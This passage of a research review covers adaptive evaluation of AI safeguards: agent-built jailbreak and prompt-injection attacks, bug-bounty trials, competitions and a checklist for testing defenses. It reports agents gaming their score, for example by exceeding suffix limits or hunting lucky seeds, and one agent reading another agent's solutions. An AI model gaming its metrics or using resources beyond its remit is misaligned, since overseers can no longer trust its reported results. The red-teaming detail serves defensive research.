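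Most of the progress came from merging published methods and tuning the result. In the first safeguard run, the agent combined one method's smoothing of gradients over time with another's rule for choosing replacement tokens. The second run produced a very different algorithm, which changes several tokens at once and repeatedly restarts from a slightly scrambled version of its best suffix. In the random-token task, however, agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same algorithm with different settings.

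Recombination still achieved more than tuning alone. The researchers gave Optuna, a standard tool for tuning settings, 100 trials on each of 25 published methods. The agent beat the best tuned method by its sixth experiment and eventually reached a loss ten times lower. A³ could only choose whole algorithms and run them in sequence, whereas these agents could take algorithms apart.

*Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithms. It suggests that the set-up may explain this, because every experiment was a complete attack run, while a human researcher would also test half-formed ideas and look at how individual attacks fail. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

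### Gaming the score

An agent that is told to lower a number may do so without improving the attack. In the first safeguard run, the agent began doing this after about 95 versions, when it had run out of real improvements. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each run from the best suffix of the previous one, which got around the limit on computation. The loss on the development request fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but the methods did no better on new requests. This is the same problem as the inconsistent loss function, but here it misled the program designing the attack.

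Testing on unseen targets exposed those tricks, but not one that GPT-5.5 found in the random-token task. The suffix was longer than the output it had to elicit, so the agent put the desired output into the starting suffix. This worked on new random targets and gave the lowest loss of any method there. The researchers considered it valid but useless for their purpose, told the agent not to pursue it, and left it out of the main comparison. On Meta-SecAlign, it did worse than the tuned published methods.

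In another run, a GPT-5.5 agent found a Claude agent using the same processors, looked at the Claude agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. They also decided when an agent should move on to a new target model. The loop can run without a person, but these results came from runs that people watched and sometimes corrected.

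### How much freedom to give the agent

An agent that may change anything has more ways to cheat, so it matters how much that freedom improves its attacks. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) measured this for jailbreaks in *AUTORISE*. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, edits a program that generates jailbreak prompts. A separate program, which the agent can't change, runs the prompts against the target for five minutes and has three judge models vote on each answer. The agent keeps an edit only if the score goes up. The success rate makes up 60% of the score, and the rest rewards variety, novelty and coverage of different harms and targets.

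The researchers ran three versions for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. All three started with the same nine attack techniques.

| What the agent could change | Success rate in the best cycle | Average over cycles 18 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 55% | 46% |
| Settings and new prompt templates | 83% | 64% |
| Anything in the program | 85% | 79% |

Full freedom adds 15 points over new templates on average, but only two points when the strongest attacks are compared. Gautam and colleagues emphasize the averages, which include edits that the agent tried and then rejected, whereas an evaluator would normally keep the strongest attack found. In both columns, the agent gained a lot from being allowed to write new templates instead of only adjusting numbers. Each version ran only once, against one model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

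Full freedom may matter more against stronger models. The starting techniques succeeded only 1 to 2% of the time against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The agent then turned to two others, which produced 97% of its successes. Gautam and colleagues call these two techniques inventions, but the agent's instructions listed attack techniques and gave hints about frontier models, so it is unclear how much the agent came up with itself.

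People also had to correct the score before the agent could use it. The researchers first had the judges apply the StrongREJECT criteria, but the judges often marked an answer as harmful merely for discussing the topic. The researchers then wrote new criteria and checked them against 1,100 answers that people had labeled. On average, people agreed with 91.3% of the judges' harmful verdicts under the new criteria, up from 66.5%. With the old criteria, the agent could have raised its score by getting the target to discuss a topic harmlessly.

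### Surviving an agent as the minimum bar

*Claudini* proposes that every new defense should have to withstand attacks designed by agents. It argues that if a defense fails, claims about its robustness "are not credible". It does not propose that a defense that passes should be considered robust.

This instruction is much more specific than "try hard to break the defense". A reviewer can ask which agent the designers used, what library it started with, how many experiments it ran and how much computation each attack got. Following the instruction is also affordable. The *Claudini* agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing up to $200, with five high-end graphics processors per run, and the two main AutoRISE runs cost $116 in model fees. By comparison, the thirteen attacks of 2020 took four researchers two months.

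At least one team has already followed the proposal. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes a defense that adds learned gates to a model's attention mechanism. Its designers tested the defense by running a Claudini loop against it with GPT-5.6-Sol. The agent could read the model's weights, the gate values, the gradients and the records of all earlier attempts. It could not change anything that would "break the comparison", including the random seed, the suffix length, the computing budget and the test of success. The designers developed the attack on six cases and used a separate set of 100 only once, at the end. These rules block most of the tricks from the first safeguard run.

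The rules also fixed the output that the attack tried to force. The agent could change how it searched for that output, but it couldn't switch to a different one that might work better against the defense. Attackers succeeded against several of the thirteen defenses of 2020 by changing what they aimed for. A defense might survive the agent only because the rules set a poor target, and running the loop for longer wouldn't reveal this.

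The choice of automated attacker matters too. *AutoDojo* (2026) provides a ready-made adaptive attack and uses it to test ten prompt-injection defenses. PIGuard had blocked every static attack on GPT-4o-mini, but AutoDojo's attack succeeded against it 28.0% of the time. Some system-level defenses, which cover more than the prompt, held up better. *AutoPI* (2026) then re-tested three of these that had kept AutoDojo's success rate below 10%. It reused existing injections without adapting them, so it treats its success rates as lower bounds.

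*AutoPI* recommends that evaluations report which classes of attack technique they covered, alongside the success rate. This would help with the minimum bar, because readers can't tell what an agent tried from its name and budget. An agent might spend 100 experiments on variations of one idea, as GPT-5.5 nearly did with GCG. But *AutoPI* measures coverage against its own list of techniques, so it can't identify a missing kind of attack unless that kind is on the list.

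### What people still decided

The table shows who made the main decisions in each of the four projects.

| Decision | A³ | AutoAdvExBench | Claudini | AutoRISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and test of success | people | people | people | people |
| The number to optimize | program, from a list | agent | people | people |
| The attack algorithm | program, from a list | agent | agent | agent |
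| Starting techniques or steps | people | people | people | people |

People will have to keep choosing the threat model, because it is part of the claim under test, but they may not have to choose the loss function. For an image classifier, a program can check directly whether an altered image stays within the threat model's limit and gets a wrong label. An agent could start with only that check and work out its own loss function, as the experts did in 2020. This is the task that AutoAdvExBench sets, and the one on which agents had the least success.

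These projects refute the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" if it means that only a person can fit an attack to a defense. A³ did this automatically in 2021, and on three defenses it did about as well as experts. None of these results contradicts the stronger claim that no tool will ever evaluate a defense comprehensively, though no human expert will either. It is still unclear whether an agent can match good attackers when breaking a defense requires a new idea. *Claudini* doesn't settle this, because it compares its agents with published algorithms and not with skilled people attacking the same model. A better test would have a current agent and experts attack the same several defenses, all published after the agent's training data ends.

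"Run this agent for 100 experiments" is also an unusual kind of procedure, because it specifies who should look for an attack and for how long, but not what they should do. Two agents with the same instructions wrote different algorithms, which succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. A machine now does the trial and error instead of a person, but the work is still easier to check. Another team can run the same agent again, read its log and combine the attacks from several runs, which it couldn't do with an expert's two months of effort.

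Designers can also test against the agent repeatedly and, as with AutoAttack, may end up with a defense that is strong only against that attacker. Repeating the evaluation with an agent released after the defense was finished would help, since the designers couldn't have tuned the defense against it.

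## Specifying the effort instead of the steps

An evaluator can specify effort for people, just as they can require an agent to run 100 experiments. The evaluator states who will try to break the defense, for how long, with what access and for what reward, instead of listing attacks. Readers can then check how hard people tried, although they still have to decide how much the failed effort proves.

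### Failed attacks as evidence in cryptography

Cryptographers have long relied on this kind of evidence. Nobody has proved that AES, the cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic, is hard to break. People trust it because its full design has been public since the late 1990s and specialists have found no practical attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose it through an open competition, in which rival designers had an incentive to look for flaws.

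SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, had similar support. David Jao and Luca De Feo published the underlying idea in 2011. Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a small version, and in July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of a competition for schemes that resist quantum computers. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on the smallest version proposed for real use. The attack recovered the secret key in about an hour on a single processor core.

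The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, so someone who knew the theorem and saw the connection could have broken SIKE at any time in those eleven years. The years of scrutiny were weaker evidence of security than they seemed, because few of the people examining SIKE knew the relevant mathematics. The public trial still exposed the flaw before NIST could make SIKE a standard. A safeguard on a language model rarely gets a trial that long before its developer replaces it.

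Finding an attack and using it also take very different amounts of effort. SIKE's weakness took eleven years to find, but anyone with the published code could then exploit it in an hour. Similarly, a jailbreak can be hard to find but easy to use once somebody shares it.

### Anthropic's prize program and public demonstration

Anthropic tested a jailbreak defense this way in two trials with different outcomes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the defense, in which separate classifier models check the main model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. The developers train these classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

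Participants in the trials looked for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues define this as a prompting approach that reliably gets detailed harmful information on the vast majority of queries in a domain. They chose this target because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions. In the prize program, a jailbreak had to work on ten set questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

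Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page published with the paper, reports the later public demonstration.

| | Prize program | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | two months | seven days |
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions to answer | ten | eight |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
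| Universal jailbreaks | none | one, and one borderline case |

None of the 113 reports in the prize program contained answers to all ten questions. If answers had to be as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report contained more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A checklist written for the classifiers might well have missed that error, because the error was in the surrounding system.

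Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the demonstration. Four participants did so on the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal.

The demonstration was easier for attackers in some respects. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas participants in the prize program mostly got one round of feedback and one retry. The defense was probably different too. The prize program's prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical, and Anthropic had since built a more permissive version covering chemical weapons, the subject of the demonstration.

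But chance alone could explain the different outcomes. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability that they find none in $H$ hours is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda H}$$

At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, there would be a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. This assumes a constant rate, which is a simplification because the successes all came at the end. Even so, 4,720 hours without a success is much weaker evidence than it sounds.

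*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) tests the next version of the defense and reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks. No attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. By the same calculation, a defense as weak as the one in the demonstration would pass a test of that length 63% of the time. The new system may be far stronger, and its attackers may have been more skilled, but the number of hours doesn't establish either.

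Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the prize program set a single universal jailbreak as its goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues publish the partial results but defend the stricter goal, arguing that partial success is of little use in a long process. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each of ten necessary answers, and the chances are independent, the probability of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The argument is reasonable for a long process in which every step is difficult, but much less so if one or two answers would enable most of the harm.

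### Turning attacker effort into an estimate of risk

A number of hours doesn't show whether a defense is good enough. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has proposed a process for deciding this. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
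2. Describe the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from expert attacks, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and have third parties collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the justification.

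This is a written procedure, and the institute supplies a template of questions for it. It organizes the argument around the attacks but leaves the attacks to the people carrying them out. The institute expects to update both documents as the field advances.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the process for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The developer hires attackers, gives them a representative set of harmful requests, and records how many each attacker gets answered over time. The curves show how much time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards.

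To turn that time into risk, the developer estimates how many people a year will attempt some large-scale harm ($a$), the damage from each success ($D$), and the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying ($f_T$). If $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$, the expected yearly damage is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

Safeguards reduce $R$ by making each level of success take longer. Suppose an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day to an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards for $r$ requests takes an extra $E(r)$ days. Then

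$$p_{\text{protected}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unprotected}}(r/Q)$$

In an invented example, a harmful project needs 60 answers at two a day, and anyone who gets them all has a 5% chance of success. The project takes 30 days without safeguards, or 90 if evading the safeguards adds 60 days. Ten people attempt it each year, of whom 40% would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 90. The safeguards therefore reduce expected successes from 0.2 a year to 0.025. The developer then subtracts the successes expected if the assistant did not exist, and compares the remainder with the acceptable level.

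This gives evaluators a reason to stop, which the instruction to try hard does not. A breakable defense is good enough if breaking it takes longer than nearly all the relevant attackers would spend. The argument works only if the hired attackers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the hired attackers to be more skilled on average than the novices in the threat model, have at least the same resources and information, earn large sums for success, and hold no shares in the company.

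The developer must also keep testing after release, because a shared jailbreak could reduce $E(r)$ to almost nothing for everyone. In a simulation with example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer who reacted within one month would be in time. The model doesn't cover harms that need only a few requests or happen within days. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Most of the parameters come from expert judgment, so carefully measured hours can still produce an unreliable risk estimate.

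### Large public competitions

Open competitions can collect far more attempts than a hired team. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an injection usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing this in its final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once.

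The results depend heavily on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts, and participants broke it in all 37 scenarios. For most purposes the share of scenarios is the better measure, because an attacker needs only one successful attempt and can discard the failures.

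Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. This reasoning accounts for the participants' unusual knowledge but not for their limited skill and time. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

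Organizers have also made the contest a recurring event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a new three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents, and calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. Reflection is a co-sponsor, so that isn't an independent judgment. The results of one-off tests become outdated, and repeating the contest with new scenarios and current models addresses that weakness.

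### What an hour of attack measures

An hour is a poor unit of effort because attackers differ so much. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues studied, one participant contributed all 63 attacks in the most widely applicable group. These attacks were nearly identical and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the contest would have had almost as many participants but might have missed its most general attack. The human contest run by Nasr and colleagues showed a similar gap between individuals and a crowd.

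Rewards matter too. Anthropic's prize program paid about $20 per estimated hour, which is low for skilled security work, although the top prize may have mattered more to the best attackers than the average payout did. It also paid participants once an answer reached half the unprotected model's level of detail. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

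The number of hours is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs, adjusted using participants' own reports, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may make the estimate too high. Tools also change what someone can do in an hour. Some participants already used language models to help develop attacks, and a person with a late-2026 agent can try far more ideas than someone working in early 2025. A report of "3,000 hours" therefore needs a date and a list of tools as well as a description of the attackers.

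### Thousands of successes from a few techniques

A count of successful attacks may include the same technique many times, although it seems to avoid these problems. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports an example in which researchers trained AI agents to resist attacks found by two automated tools. In three of four tests, the tool that had found more attacks produced the weaker defense.

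He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, trained two small models on attacks from the tools RL-Hammer and PISmith, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of correct behavior. They then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and training method | Training attacks: RL-Hammer | Training attacks: PISmith | Hijacked: RL-Hammer | Hijacked: PISmith |
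|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 | 8 |

The full results are less striking than "three of four" suggests. On Llama-8B the two collections were nearly the same size, so we can learn little from those rows about the effect of having more attacks. On Qwen3-4B, where PISmith found far more attacks, the larger collection did much worse with one training method and slightly better with the other. The study shows that more successes need not produce a stronger defense, but not that they usually produce a weaker one.

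He and colleagues think RL-Hammer and PISmith kept reusing a few techniques. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, which an attacker model can vary without changing its technique. To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then condensed the descriptions into a smaller set of techniques. Another model scored, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early.

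Their own tool, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward for successes that the known techniques don't explain. It reached about 0.60, and training on its attacks gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four settings. But PIPETTE also found the most attacks, so variety may not be the only reason for the low rate. The researchers acknowledge this, and have not checked the scoring model against human judgments.

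This experiment measures how useful attacks are for training, but repetition causes a similar problem in evaluation. A thousand failed attempts with one technique give little evidence about whether others would work, so *AutoPI* recommends reporting the techniques covered.

The tests of PIPETTE's finished defense suggest that a statement of effort is more informative when it also reports what the same effort does to an undefended model. He and colleagues gave an automated search up to 248 attempts on each of the 40 tasks. Against GPT-OSS-20B, the search hijacked 37 tasks before PIPETTE's training and 4 afterward, so the defense clearly stopped attacks that this search could find. Against Llama-8B, it hijacked 7 tasks before the training and 1 afterward. Because the search failed on 33 of the 40 tasks even without the added defense, the Llama-8B result can't provide strong evidence that the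 defense works.

The search instructions also included nothing specific to PIPETTE, although the study's threat model assumes an attacker who knows the defense. The 248 attempts therefore measure what an attacker could do through persistence and feedback, but not by studying the design.

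## What a checklist for adaptive evaluation can and cannot contain

The seven attempts to specify adaptive evaluation wrote down different parts of the work and left the rest for someone to supply.

| Attempt | What it specified | Who supplied the missing idea | What it caught | What got past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs and checklist, 2018–2019 | known flaws, and results that a sound evaluation must show | the evaluator | contradictions in Sabre's published figures | papers that named standard attacks as their adaptive ones |
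| Thirteen defenses, 2020 | a routine for studying a defense, and six themes | four expert researchers | overestimated robustness in all thirteen | most other new defenses, because the work took two months |
| AutoAttack, 2020 | four attacks with fixed settings | nobody | inflated figures for 48 of 49 deterministic models | the weaknesses of MeanSparse |
| Tests of the attack, 2021–2022 | alarms and planted adversarial examples | the evaluator, who had to repair the attack | 11 of 13 flawed evaluations | EMPIR's evaluation, which aimed its attack at the wrong goal |
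| Twelve language-model defenses, 2025 | a loop that proposes, scores and improves prompts | people, who wrote scores and competed for prizes | failures in all twelve | for the automated search, about a third of the scenarios that people broke |
| Programs and agents, 2021–2026 | a list of parts to combine, or a number of experiments | a program or agent, starting from published attacks | 27% robust accuracy in a detector where AutoAttack had found 78% | most of the real defenses in AutoAdvExBench |
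| Stated effort | who attacks, for how long and for what reward | the people attacking | a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers | the flaw in SIKE, for eleven years |

In every attempt except AutoAttack, a person or a program had to find the weakness of each defense. AutoAttack skips this step, but it works mainly on the kinds of model that RobustBench accepts. The written parts of these attempts were better at exposing poor evaluations than at producing good attacks, so a checklist should mostly list the evidence needed to show that an attack was good.

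### Twelve items

Each item below comes from a failure in one of the seven cases. A reader can check items marked "reader" from the published paper, code can run items marked "program", and items marked "judgment" require someone who understands the defense.

| Part | Item | Failure behind it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and access | 1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits, and use separate code to check that successful attacks respect them. | The first tailored attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" exceeded the limit tenfold. | program |
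| | 2. Give the attacker the whole defense and a description of it. | A search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without a description and 95% with one. | reader |
| Attack design | 3. Write down why the defense might fail, and attack it there. | The designers of The Odds are Odd reused an attack on a different detector. | judgment |
| | 4. Show that a better loss or score means a more successful attack. | The attack on Asymmetrical Adversarial Training could improve its loss without fooling the defense. | judgment |
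| Evidence that the attack worked | 5. Run the same attack on the undefended system, or on one with a planted weakness. | AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. | program |
| | 6. Look for impossible results, such as a weaker attack beating a stronger one, and repair the attack. | Neither designers nor reviewers acted on the contradictions in the Sabre paper. | program |
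| Effort spent | 7. Report attempts, computation, hours and tools, and whether successes were still rising at the end. | Models that withstood nearly every one-round attack failed more often over 15 rounds. | reader |
| | 8. Use attacks that differ in technique, and count a target as broken if any of them works. | Each of AutoAttack's four attacks, used alone, would have overestimated some model. | program |
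| Scoring | 9. Check success with code, or have people check a sample of the judge model's verdicts. | People confirmed only 1,437 of 6,642 answers that a judge had marked as harmful. | reader |
| | 10. Report how much ordinary work the defended system still does. | PIGuard cut an agent's completed tasks from 74% to 39%. | program |
| Release | 11. Release the code, the model and the attack attempts. | Carlini traced Sabre's masking to a bug by reading the code. | reader |
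| | 12. Let people who had no part in the defense attack the finished version. | An outside attack put MeanSparse below the network it had modified. | reader |

The list specifies no attack or number of steps because such details go out of date fastest. Only the two items on attack design depend on judgment, but a team that completed only the other ten could still end up with a thoroughly documented weak attack. Item 5 would expose some of these attacks, but an attack can work well on the undefended system and still fail against the defense for a reason that a small change to the attack would fix, as PGD did against k-Winners-Take-All.

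### Applying the list to a test of Progent

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports a first run of its own protocol. The run tests Progent, which uses a set of rules to check every action an agent tries to take. Ordinary code applies the rules, but a language model writes them and may loosen them as the agent reads new data. The adaptive attack targets that model with injected text that presents a harmful action as a routine, already approved step, to try to get the model to permit it.

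The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and attempted eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Application | No defense, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
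| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly stopped most of the fixed attacks. The 2.6% figure is harder to interpret, because an attacker who knows the defense can always use the fixed attack and so should never do worse than it. The researchers suggest that the disguise also made the injection less forceful, so the agent obeyed it less often. They could have tested this by running the disguised attack on the undefended agent, but they don't report doing so.

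Item 8 changes the headline number. An attacker who may use either attack succeeds on at least as many targets as the better attack alone, and at most as many as the sum of the two. The success rate is therefore 3.7% to 5.6% for banking and 10.8% to 15.0% for Slack, with a mean over the three applications of 4.8% to 6.9%. The disguise may also have helped in banking, where the rise of 1.8 percentage points is larger than either standard deviation (0.7 and 1.3). The paper dismisses that rise as within one standard deviation.

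| Item | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and limits | met | The attacker controls untrusted text and knows the defense, but cannot change the model or the checking code. |
| 2. Whole defense | partly | The researchers knew how Progent works, but their attack used no feedback from it. |
| 3. Reason for failure | met | They identified the rule-writing model as the weak point. |
| 4. Loss or score | not met | The attack had to persuade two models, and its wording addressed one at the expense of the other. |
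| 5. Undefended system | not met | Only the fixed attack ran on it. |
| 6. Impossible results | not met | The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, and nobody repaired it. |
| 7. Effort | partly | The paper gives the hardware and number of runs, but not the time spent designing the attack. |
| 8. Different attacks | not met | There was one adaptive template, and the paper reports it separately from the fixed attack. |
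| 9. Scoring | met | AgentDojo's code checks whether the harmful action happened. |
| 10. Ordinary work | met | Under the fixed attack, completed tasks fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. |
| 11. Release | unclear | The paper names its scripts and says that the logs are retained, but not where to get them. |
| 12. Outside attackers | met | The researchers did not design Progent, although their company builds products on this kind of defense. |

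The researchers acknowledge most of these gaps and conclude only that the result is consistent with Progent being a harder target than earlier defenses. Two of the gaps would be easy to close. Item 5 needs one more set of runs, and work on item 8 could start with the existing logs. We still wouldn't know whether an optimized attack could succeed, or whether an attack could reach its goal using only actions the rules already permit. A stronger agent might also be easier to exploit, since this one ignored every injection in the Workspace application.

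### What no list supplies

An evaluator still has to form a hypothesis about the defense, turn it into something to optimize, and decide when to stop. Derya and Sunar (2026) had to do all three in *Revisiting JBShield*.

JBShield is a jailbreak detector that computes a "toxic" score and a "jailbreak" score from a language model's internal activations and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. The JBShield paper reported a 0% success rate for adapted versions of the gradient attack GCG on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar hypothesized that an attacker needs to lower only one of the scores. This follows directly from the rule for combining them, but it is specific to JBShield, so a general checklist could only include an instruction to look for similar weaknesses.

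It wasn't clear from the hypothesis which score to lower, or whether lowering it would be enough. Derya and Sunar tried several loss functions on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the number of requests for which an attack both avoided detection and got a harmful answer. Where they tried several settings, it shows the result for the best one.

| What the attack tried to reduce | Successes out of 100 |
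|---|---|
| The model's internal signs of refusal | 6 |
| The jailbreak score | 0 |
| Both scores, equally weighted | 14 |
| The toxic score | 47 |
| The toxic score and signs of refusal | 47 |

Lowering the jailbreak score took only a few steps, but the model then gave no harmful answers, so this loss was inconsistent.

The paper reports the last two results as 50.0% and 53.4% and presents the combined loss as the stronger attack. These percentages cover only the requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt, 94 for the first result and 88 for the second. Each attack succeeded on 47 of the full 100 requests.

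Derya and Sunar then propose their own detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). RTV takes 15 measurements of how strongly the model's activations point toward refusal, and flags prompts whose measurements differ from those of both ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts. It caught all 164 prompts made to beat JBShield. The best adaptive attack on RTV succeeded 7% of the time.

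That figure may owe something to a faulty loss. The attack minimizes a sum that includes the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{d^2 + 10^{-6}}$$

where $d$ is the prompt's distance from typical harmless prompts and $\lambda$ is a weight. The paper describes this term as pulling the prompt toward the harmless ones. But the term gets smaller as $d$ grows, so minimizing it pushes the prompt away from them. This may be only a misprint. However, the smallest of the five weights the researchers tried worked best, as one would expect if the term was hindering the attack. RTV also missed 42% of prompts from PAIR, an existing attack that knows nothing about RTV. The paper doesn't report how many of those prompts got harmful answers, but they would be an obvious starting point for a better attack.

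The decision to stop is also open to question. Each attack on RTV was limited to 600 steps and used 514.5 on average. Successful attacks needed only 181 on average, which Derya and Sunar take as a sign that the remaining requests are inherently harder. But some of the failed attacks might have succeeded with more steps. A checklist can require another run with 1,200 steps, but the evaluator still has to judge whether a different loss would work and whether looking for one is worth another month.

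### When the list becomes a target

A published test can lower standards if people treat it as sufficient. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues describe a case. In a 2017 paper, Carlini and David Wagner tested some defenses against an attacker who didn't know a defense was present. Their only aim was to show that some defenses failed even then. By 2019, they regretted not making this explicit and were asking researchers not to cite the paper to justify testing against such an attacker.

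Authors who expect reviewers to go through a list will tend to give each item the acceptable answer that takes the least work. For item 3 that might be a sentence naming a plausible weakness and a standard attack, and for item 5 a planted weakness that any attack would find. Reviewers can make this worse by counting items. The test of Progent meets five of the twelve, but that total means little, because the lack of a run on the undefended agent is enough to make its main result ambiguous, and would be even if the other eleven items were met.

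Tramèr and colleagues ask researchers not to use their thirteen attacks as templates. They recommend that papers include only adaptive attacks in the main evaluation and move non-adaptive ones to an appendix. Reviewers could also ask for the attacks that failed and what the team changed after each one. Such a record is harder to fake, and outsiders can see from it which ideas nobody tried. Item 12 is probably the best protection, because outside attackers don't need to follow the list.

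### Proof within a stated limit

A proof of robustness removes the need to find a good attack. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs wherever a model allows them. One widely used method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than a radius $R$, measured in Euclidean distance, can alter that answer:

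$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The most common class has a probability of at least $p_A$ under the noise, and every other class has at most $p_B$. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.99 and $p_B$ is 0.01, then

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16$$

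The guarantee covers every attack within that distance, including ones nobody has invented yet. It holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, because the evaluator estimates the probabilities from samples.

The radius is small compared with the limits used in most attack research. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness levels gives a distance of about 1.74, outside the radius in the example. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. But an ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 values, and changing each by one brightness level gives a distance of about 1.5.

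Proofs for language models need a similar limit on the attacker. Erase-and-check, a defense that Derya and Sunar mention, runs a safety check on shortened versions of each prompt. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, and the defense works if the check recognizes that request as harmful. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request.

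### Vassilev's argument that every guardrail has a bypass

Vassilev (2025), a senior scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. NIST announced the article, published in IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026, as a mathematical proof that some prompt will always get an AI system to disregard its rules. The proof gives no method for finding such a prompt.

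The argument adapts a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Take the set of all prompts that a policy blocks. Vassilev argues that this set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text.
2. For a number $n$, consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits." There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
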